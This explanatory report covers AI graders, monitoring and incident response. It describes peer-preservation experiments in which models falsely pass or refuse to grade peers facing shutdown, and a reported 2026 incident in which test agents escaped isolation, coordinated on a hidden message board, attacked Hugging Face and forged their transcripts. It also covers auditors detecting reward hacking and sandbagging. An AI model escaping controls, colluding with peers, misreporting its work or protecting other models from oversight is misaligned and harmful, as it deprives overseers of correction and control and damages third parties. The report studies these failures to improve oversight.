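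She is right that the cause makes no difference to an owner with a false grade, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict when the next one will come. If the models are role-playing, false grades should become less common as the setting looks less like fiction. If they have learned to put avoiding harm to others above almost everything else, false grades should appear wherever a low grade would hurt someone.

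The replication offers some support for the idea that models have learned to avoid harm. It replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested protected the employee about as much as they had protected the agent, although the replication could have missed small differences. Models that favoured other AIs would have protected the agent more. The result also suggests that companies using AI to assess their staff may get assessments that are too lenient.

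The replication covered five of the original models and found the same direction of effect in most scenarios, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. Its rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own setup unchanged, perhaps because Google had altered the model. Each condition had 50 runs, so a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

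Some models object openly. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and harmful, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Dawn Song didn't know why the model behaved this way. Kahn points out that Anthropic promises to try to preserve the weights of retired models in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. Claude may have inferred from this that deletion is bad, but the constitution has no instruction to protect other models.

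A refusal to grade can obstruct oversight, so the researchers record it separately. But it is much less damaging than a false grade, because the owner knows that the work has not been graded. If a grader refuses only when the honest grade would be a fail, the refusal reveals the grade. It works like an escalation, as long as a person receives it. But if the system lets an agent continue until a failing grade arrives, a refusal protects the agent as well as a false grade would.

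Models also differ too much for a general rule. Of the four models in Rundong Yang's experiment, some strategically overrode the decision, some refused on principle and some complied fully. An owner therefore has to test the particular model that will do the grading. A small, cheap model isn't safe by default, since smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect their peers more. More reasoning isn't a dependable remedy either, because in the replication it increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

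### Leniency that no one paid for

Peer-preservation doesn't fit neatly with any of the three explanations for a false pass. Some of the critics knew the right grade, so they didn't have a blind spot, and the models seem to treat people much as they treat other AI systems. The other agent gave nothing in return, so there was no bargain either. In these experiments, knowing that a low grade would hurt a colleague was often enough to make a grader protect that colleague.

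In the terms of Tirole's model, the supervisor gives the agent's survival a weight of its own, v, and the condition for honest reporting becomes:

R ≥ k·L + v

When nobody pays for silence, k·L is zero, but the reward still has to exceed v. An owner can work out the most a bribe could be, because the agent won't pay more than it stands to lose, but v has no such limit. Even an owner who knew v would need to offer something the grader values, and an AI grader has no use for 100 or any other sum.

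Developers can try to reduce v through training, but general training may not be enough. The replication tested an open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three successive stages of training. The summed rate of the four misaligned behaviours hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points, but one behaviour became rarer while another became more common. This was a single small model, and its training didn't target peer-preservation, but the result is a reason to test for every form of protection, since a grader may stop tampering and start lying instead.

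Owners can also change what the grader knows. Tirole describes how organisations weaken the ties between supervisors and the people they supervise by moving civil servants between posts, hiring outside consultants, and keeping the referees of academic papers anonymous. Such measures are much easier to use with AI systems than with people, who take time to learn a new job. An owner can start each grading with an empty memory, remove the other agent's name and history, and leave out what will happen to that agent if it fails.

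Removing the grader's history with the agent should help, because models did more to protect partners they trusted. But they also protected partners they had reason to distrust, so this probably won't be enough, and the owner needs to hide the consequences of the grade as well. Both measures remove useful information. A grader with no memory can't notice that an agent has made the same mistake five times, and one that doesn't know what the grade is for can't take more care when the stakes are high.

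If the work has an answer key, the owner doesn't need an AI grader, because an ordinary program can compare 20 answers with the key and add up the score. This is an impersonal rule of the kind Tirole describes, and like other such rules it can't settle questions of judgment, such as whether an agent was right to restart a database during a sale.

Someone still has to check the grader, and a second AI grader may be just as protective. Tirole notes the same difficulty with special police units that watch the police. However, a person can usefully check a small sample. If a grader has falsely passed 20 agents and a person regrades a random tenth of all passes, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. One false pass may be an honest mistake, but it is a good reason to regrade the rest, because copies of the same model are likely to share the same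 habits.

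## Triage and incident response in the Hugging Face attack and at Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff and monitoring tools at OpenAI had detected signs of trouble since late May. Detection therefore worked at least some of the time, and much of what went wrong was in triage and incident response.

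### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses by itself. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were meant to have no open internet access and no contact with agents working on other tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The agents rarely gave up on these, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for answers in places they weren't supposed to go.

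All the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages. They discovered they could leave notes for one another there, and the notes grew into an unsanctioned message board where agents shared ways of reaching the internet. Some then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacking Hugging Face directly.

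OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes several agents that called the activity unethical and took no part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI doesn't report that any of them alerted a person. Another agent hesitated to run code on a real company's servers because its task didn't cover that, and it looked for an approver. A second agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first took this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no authority to approve anything.

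### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's account contains four occasions on which someone or something at the company noticed the agents misbehaving.

| Date | What noticed it | What people decided | Who could stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | OpenAI reports no decision | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue | OpenAI doesn't say |
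| 5 July | Monitoring systems, after an outage | Responders repaired the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 19 July | A security monitoring tool | Responders began stopping the runs | The incident responders |

OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitoring tools used AI. The triage and the decisions seem to have been entirely human.

In May, the team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. What the team did with this information is unknown. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its shorter account, published the same day, uses "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

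On 27 June the tool detected port scanning, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to see which respond. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. So two weeks before the break-in, responders knew much of what was happening. OpenAI gives no reason for letting the evaluation continue. Staff may have thought scanning was normal in a hacking test, even though the agents were scanning OpenAI's own research network. The word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the final say, but OpenAI doesn't name that person or say whether the question reached them.

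The agents then used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, and OpenAI told the supplier about the weakness. The leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and again on 27 June. Responders had repaired the software, but the agents kept trying to get out when evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July they had both internet access and a new message board.

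OpenAI's timeline lists no alerts between this restart and 19 July, and the whole attack on Hugging Face happened in that period. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI system had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July was for unusual activity inside OpenAI, where the agents were by then attacking the company's own systems. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. People at the two companies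 established the link by comparing what each had found, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July.

Shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with this family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use. Responders who have the authority to stop a model also need to know everywhere it is running.

All three dated alerts fell on a weekend, but OpenAI doesn't say whether that affected the response. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated OpenAI's key findings. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which published an independent review, to examine only 7 to 13 July. All four warnings fell outside those dates. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an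 Incident Response Failure* (2026), written by security advisers, treats OpenAI's report as evidence of significant gaps in monitoring and governance. That seems fair, and OpenAI's own report is unlikely to exaggerate the gaps.

### AI triage at Hugging Face

For triage, Hugging Face uses a language model to read records from its security tools and try to separate real attacks from the daily noise. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the connections among these signals revealed the break-in.

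But the discovery did not lead to a quick response. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July at 16:07 UTC. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later, more detailed report, puts the last action about 46 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Several security tools produced signals during that time, but nothing raised the severity of the alerts, so nobody recognised them as one attack while it was under way. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday.

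Security researchers described the attack as noisy and its techniques as old, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, so stealth doesn't explain the delay. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that such signals didn't reliably arrive that quickly before. The AI triager seems to have been better at detecting the attack than the company was at alerting a responder.

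Hugging Face doesn't publish a miss rate for its triage system, and one detected attack is little evidence of how many the system would miss. A company can estimate the rate only by having people read some of the alerts that the AI dismissed. Suppose the AI sorts 10,000 alerts and passes 100 to staff, who find that 20 are real attacks. If staff read only those 100, they will see no sign of missed attacks. If they also read a random 500 of the 9,900 dismissed alerts and find one real attack, they can estimate that the AI dismissed about 20 real attacks in total, a miss rate of 50%. That estimate rests on a single missed attack, however, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 85%. To narrow that range, staff would have to read thousands more alerts, and the AI was supposed to spare them that work.

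AI was more clearly useful after the discovery. Hugging Face had language-model agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which they did in hours rather than the usual days. The log was still hard to read. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, it mixed events with the agents' own monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands because the filters couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to use an AI responder should test it beforehand on material from a real attack, because the responder may otherwise be unavailable during an incident.

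### From an alert to a stop

An alert prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can halt the work and who does so in time. The chance that a monitor's alerts stop a harmful run is:

P(stopped) = P(alert) × P(reaches someone who can stop it, given an alert) × P(that person stops it in time, given that it reaches them)

Suppose a monitor raises an alert for 95% of harmful runs, half of these alerts reach someone with the authority to stop the run, and that person does so 60% of the time. The company then stops 28.5% of harmful runs. A monitor that detects 99% would raise that share only to 29.7%, while getting every alert to someone with authority would raise it to 57% with the original monitor.

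If nobody who can halt the work is named to receive an alert, the middle term is close to zero and the quality of the monitor hardly matters. The alert may still help an investigator months later, but it isn't a layer, because at the time it neither stops the harmful action nor reaches anyone who will. The team's observation in May was probably of this kind. Responders did receive and investigate the alert of 27 June. It still failed, either because they lacked the authority to stop the run or because they had it and judged wrongly. OpenAI's account is consistent with both explanations.

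The post-mortem paper that the SANS Institute describes recommends naming human owners for agents and giving responders, before any incident, the authority to shut agents down. Without that authority, a responder may spend the first hours of an incident looking for someone to approve a shutdown. Similarly, a designated safety lead helped teams of agents because it had both the duty to look for problems and the power to act on them.

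OpenAI has changed its rules in this direction. It is writing down which concerns staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It has also reversed the burden of proof for the most severe alerts, so responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the evaluation on 27 June if OpenAI had classed port scanning as severe, because the scanning was real and nobody could have shown that the alert was false. On 19 July, even if notifying the responders had taken another 30 minutes, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule still depends on people following it, and OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

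### What an AI responder could have changed

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the evaluations in this incident. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote in plain words what they were about to do.

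However, OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, specifically at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in it, so a test on the same incident will overstate how well they work. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and staff soon stop paying attention to a monitor that pages them every night, as they do with any other frequent prompt. A day's warning may not have been enough anyway, since staff had two weeks' warning on 27 June and let the evaluation run.

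OpenAI also tested Auto-review, its AI approver for Codex, on recordings from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. An approver acts before harm occurs, so this might have helped more than paging a sleeping engineer. But recordings can't show how the agents would have reacted to a refusal. During the incident they looked for ways around obstacles, and some might have found a way past the reviewer.

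An AI responder could probably have helped most by connecting the incidents. People at OpenAI saw the message board in May and on 27 June, but different people dealt with the damage on 5 July, and they didn't know about the board. A model that read every team's incident notes could easily have noticed that all three incidents concerned the same service. But it would have needed access to those notes, and someone would have had to be required to read its conclusions.

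It is less clear that an AI would have judged the 27 June alert better. If it had been told that the evaluation tested hacking, it could have dismissed the scanning as expected. A fixed rule may work better than judgement here. In *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, the pseudonymous engineer knightmare (2026) argues that if a job should never contact the outside world, its first outside connection is enough reason to stop it, without a language model interpreting the situation. At OpenAI the rule would also have had to cover the shared package service, since the agents reached the internet through it. Such a rule could have halted the evaluation on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

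An AI responder with the power to stop other agents could be reluctant to use it if it is built on a model similar to those in the peer-preservation experiments, which interfered with the shutdown of other models. Agents could also target a responder running on the same systems, as the agents at OpenAI obtained credentials belonging to the security tool that was monitoring them.

The risk is smaller if the responder can stop work but can't restart it, because a mistaken stop loses a few hours of testing, while a mistaken restart, like the one on 7 July, can let an attack happen. OpenAI's account doesn't identify who approved that restart, which was probably the most consequential decision in the incident.

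Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions of liability. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subpoena can demand information that the published report leaves out, including who had the authority to stop the evaluation in June.

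### The sessions Anthropic left out

Anthropic also had incidents in 2026, and it was slow to find at least one of them. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares them with OpenAI's. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems during hacking tests. The models didn't have to break out, because a third-party test environment had live internet access by mistake, while the instructions described an offline simulation. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but others carried on.

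The company had reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions and found these three cases, about one in every 47,000 sessions. When harm is this rare, triage is difficult even with good tools. A system that flagged only 1% of harmless sessions would have produced about 1,410 false alarms alongside the three real cases.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early prototype of Claude Opus 4.6. The review had missed it because some sessions had been left out, and Anthropic found it when it examined those. The effect of such a gap is easy to calculate. If a share u of harmful sessions lies outside a review, and the reviewers miss a share m of the harmful sessions they do examine, the overall miss rate is:

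u + (1 − u)·m

One of the four known incidents lay outside the original review, so even reviewers who never made a mistake (m = 0) would have missed a quarter of them, though four cases are too few for a reliable rate. A triager can sort only what it receives, and its results don't show what it never received. OpenAI's reasoning monitors had the same weakness. They may have worked well wherever they ran, but they didn't run on ExploitGym. A company can guard against this by comparing the number of sessions it has reviewed with an independent count of the sessions that took place, such as one from its computing records.

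Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident about eight months after it happened. According to Raftari, the company said it had notified the affected parties and engaged METR for an independent investigation. A delay like this includes the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell the people affected. Better monitoring can help a company notice incidents sooner, but faster notification calls for a rule about who must inform outsiders and how soon.

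METR published a broader judgement that month, in a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It did not think Anthropic's risk report justified confidently ruling out misalignment, and it doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, the risk will grow as Anthropic's models become more capable, unless the monitoring improves at least as fast.

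## AI agents as investigators: METR's inquiry into the attack

OpenAI brought in three outside investigators to study the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and METR published the results on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how hard it was to find out.

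The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the transcripts alone at the length of about 10,000 typical novels. At a novel a day each, the three investigators would have needed about nine years to read them. They used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with free credits from OpenAI worth roughly $400,000. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

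### Getting a complete set of records

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first handed over about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent try to trace each one to its author in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent traced only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, and this search had missed most of the relevant activity.

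OpenAI then invited the investigators back and used a simpler rule, which selected every transcript from the test that mentioned the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the AI agents traced 93 to the exact command that had posted them and probably identified who posted six more. The check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, so comparing them reveals gaps in either.

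The fuller records also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have published without knowing this.

### How the AI analysts worked

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. For each kind, the model read every transcript in sections, picked out the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions. Agents often divided their work among sub-agents, which had sub-agents of their own. Altogether, the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

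The investigators read many of the board's messages, but mostly saw the parts of the transcripts that an AI analyst had chosen. They also read some randomly chosen passages and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out, and they questioned nine of those researchers at length. But for three of the twelve searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks, they did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

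Some of the AI analysts' work was easy to check. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the analysts wrote a program that estimated it from moments when an agent saw a clock. The investigators withheld known times from the program and compared them with its estimates. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the program's estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

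Nobody could supply an answer key for whether an agent meant to deceive someone. To check that kind of judgement, a person had to understand the messages, which made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators could therefore check the analysts' arithmetic much better than their judgement, although the most important findings depended on judgement.

The investigators also needed OpenAI's help to use the AI analysts, and an outsider with an ordinary account couldn't have done the same work. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking requests initially interfered with the investigation, as commercial models' filters had with the work of Hugging Face's responders, and OpenAI gave the investigators access without them. It also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute.

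### Errors, sympathy and deception

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about the AI analysts' work. One is that the analysts made mistakes. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain, and they believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

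The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as a temporary diagnostic. The analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review it, the second analyst replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, perhaps from the repository's owner too.

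The agents were using this message board to plan the attack. Albergotti compares the argument to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job. The second analyst was supposed to check the first, but it made the account less accurate.

Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose. A transcript contains an agent's own justification for each step, and a model asked to summarise it may simply repeat those justifications. Such leniency could distort the findings even without collusion. The investigators caught the problem in an episode they examined closely, but they could not catch it in episodes that an analyst never brought to their attention. They warn that their report may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents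 were.

Their third concern is that an analyst could have lied. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly helped other agents do unauthorised things, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to cooperate with them again. METR had already found, in a June evaluation described in *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026), that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other model METR had publicly tested. In one case the model tried to get other copies of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

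Using another company's model as the analyst might have reduced the leniency, but probably not the ordinary errors, since strong models from different companies share most of those. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI would have let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided the confidentiality problem. Running it on even a sample of the transcripts would have shown whether the two models' findings agreed.

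Greenblatt himself semi-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation". METR answers doubts about using AI by saying that a similar investigation would otherwise have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. Given the volume of text, this is clearly right, but the time available and the size of the team were choices. Thirty people each reading a novel's worth of transcripts a day for three months would get through about a quarter of them, enough to test the AI's conclusions much more thoroughly.

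Even a small amount of human reading can help an AI investigation a great deal. When Anthropic tested an AI auditor on three saboteur models, it exposed only one by itself. A person found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour. METR's investigators divided the work in a similar way, with AI choosing most of what people read. This approach works only if the worst transcripts get high scores.

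### Records that agents can alter

An investigator's conclusions also depend on accurate records. The attacking agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had no such check, but because of this belief the agents developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain commands faked this way. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST".

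The fakes the investigators found were all small tests and easy to recognise, but GPT-5.6 Sol's first search for deception missed them. The investigators came across some examples in later work and then set up a search specifically for tampering, which also missed some. They can't rule out better forgeries, which would be harder to find. They argue that an agent capable of a large, undetectable forgery would probably have made some less successful attempts first, and they found none. This is reassuring, but it assumes the investigators would have noticed such attempts.

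Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that investigators should treat an AI system's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input when the system may be an adversary. The systems that record and display this material therefore need the same protection as other security-critical software. Rein adds that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from people. The agents in this attack rarely seemed to attempt this. They tried to fool the scorer, but put little or no effort into disguising their written reasoning, which became some of the best evidence against them.

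*AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which a higher chance of an audit deters some violations but encourages agents to conceal the rest more thoroughly.

Both effects can happen together, as in this simplified example. Suppose an agent loses 100 points if it is caught and 10 points if it hides a violation. An audit always finds an open violation but a hidden one only half the time.

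- If the chance of an audit is 10%, an open violation costs the agent 10 on average. A hidden one costs 15, which is 5 in expected punishment plus the 10 spent on hiding it. The agent won't bother to hide anything, and it will commit any violation worth more than 10 to it.
- If the chance rises to 40%, an open violation costs 40 and a hidden one costs 30. The agent gives up a violation worth 25, but it still commits one worth 35 and now hides it.

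If hiding didn't work, the second audit rate would deter both violations. This prediction is theoretical and assumes that agents respond to incentives this way, but it gives a practical reason to secure the records before auditing more often. OpenAI's set-up partly secured its records. Agents often edited log files they could reach, but those edits didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate system produced them.

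### How independent the inquiry was

Even with perfect records and analysts, the investigators would have depended on the company they were investigating.

| | What OpenAI controlled | What the investigators could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | It set the period and agreed to seven questions | Publish the questions and list what they left out |
| Records | It chose which transcripts to hand over | Trace random messages to look for gaps |
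| Main attacking model | It had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the attackers | Nothing |
| AI analysts | It supplied GPT-5.6 Sol and the credits | Check samples by hand |
| Published text | It could remove any non-public information | State whether the removals mattered |

The scope is the most serious of these limits. The inquiry formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. All seven questions concern the models, their instructions and the test, and none covers who at OpenAI let the evaluation continue on 27 June or who restarted it on 7 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope. The outside investigators could therefore explain very little about the conduct of the people responsible for the agents, although they could explain a great deal about what the agents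 did.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called a few weeks earlier for inquiries to establish which "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. OpenAI's terms for this inquiry were narrower, covering the agents' reasoning but excluding how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also could not experiment on the main model to see what else it would have done.

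The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. These terms were better than some METR had accepted before. For METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit the post for OpenAI's approval.

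In its defence, METR says that it took no payment apart from the credits and that it stands by its substantive conclusions. It also says that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It admits that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, which confirms that the investigators had an incentive to be tactful. Tirole expects such repeated dealing to make a supervisor lenient, even without a bribe.

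In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responds to Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that other critics have attacked evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with risks from AI.

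Investigators without such ties would have had no more power. Common Dreams quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand documents and testimony. Such a body could have asked about 27 June without OpenAI's consent.

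METR investigated with OpenAI's consent, but its report was still more damaging to the company than OpenAI's own. OpenAI also gave the investigators more data when they pointed out gaps. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's report for mostly confirming what was already known and lacking self-reflection, and finds METR's far more revealing. A voluntary inquiry can evidently embarrass the company that invited it, at least on the questions the company agreed to. A public body with legal powers would also have had to read the equivalent of 10,000 novels, so it would probably have used AI analysts too.

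### A test of AI auditors

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured how well such analysts recognise two kinds of misconduct. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. For example, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solved programming problems. It noticed that it shared some code with the grader and changed that code so that every answer would pass. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill.

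The transcripts came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of them, including 103 in which a model had hacked its reward without being told to. METR found no natural examples of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its tasks. A second model then deleted references to these instructions from the written reasoning so that the behavior would appear unprompted.

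Hall and Thompson reran METR's test with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

Sandbagging is harder to catch than reward hacking because a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest failure, while an agent that cheats usually has to write the cheat into its code. METR found that auditors needed to see an agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging, but seeing the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking. The 80% figure would probably be lower for an agent that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning.

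Real sandbagging could also be subtler than the staged examples, which METR says were often obvious. METR considers success on this dataset neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. Hall and Thompson also leave open whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, which METR needed GPT-5.6 Sol to do. An auditor with a high catch rate can recognise misconduct, but might still conceal it to protect another agent.

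### Estimating misconduct and clearing an agent

Such an auditor's usefulness depends on how common the misconduct is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts (1%) are bad, and the auditor flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The auditor flags 80 bad transcripts, misses 20 and wrongly flags 495 others. Only about one flag in seven is correct, so a flag alone is a poor reason to accuse an agent.

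The auditor seems better at clearing agents, partly because so few of them misbehaved. Only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged transcripts are bad, about 0.2%, but the rate was only 1% before the audit. Investigators usually want to clear a particular agent because they already have some reason to suspect it. If half of all agents in its position had misbehaved, the auditor would fail to flag 10 guilty agents and about 47 innocent ones out of every 100, so an agent that passed the audit would still have a 17% chance of being guilty.

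To estimate how common misconduct is, an investigator doesn't need to know which transcripts are bad. The auditor's two error rates are enough:

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%, which is correct. Hall and Thompson similarly conclude from their tests that AI auditors are extremely useful for measuring how common misconduct is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

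However, when misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can badly distort the formula's estimate. If the auditor's false alarm rate on these transcripts were actually 6%, it would flag 6.74% of them, and an investigator who assumed 5% would estimate that 2.3% were bad, more than twice the true share. The same error matters much less when misconduct is common. If 20% of the transcripts were bad, the investigator would estimate 21%.

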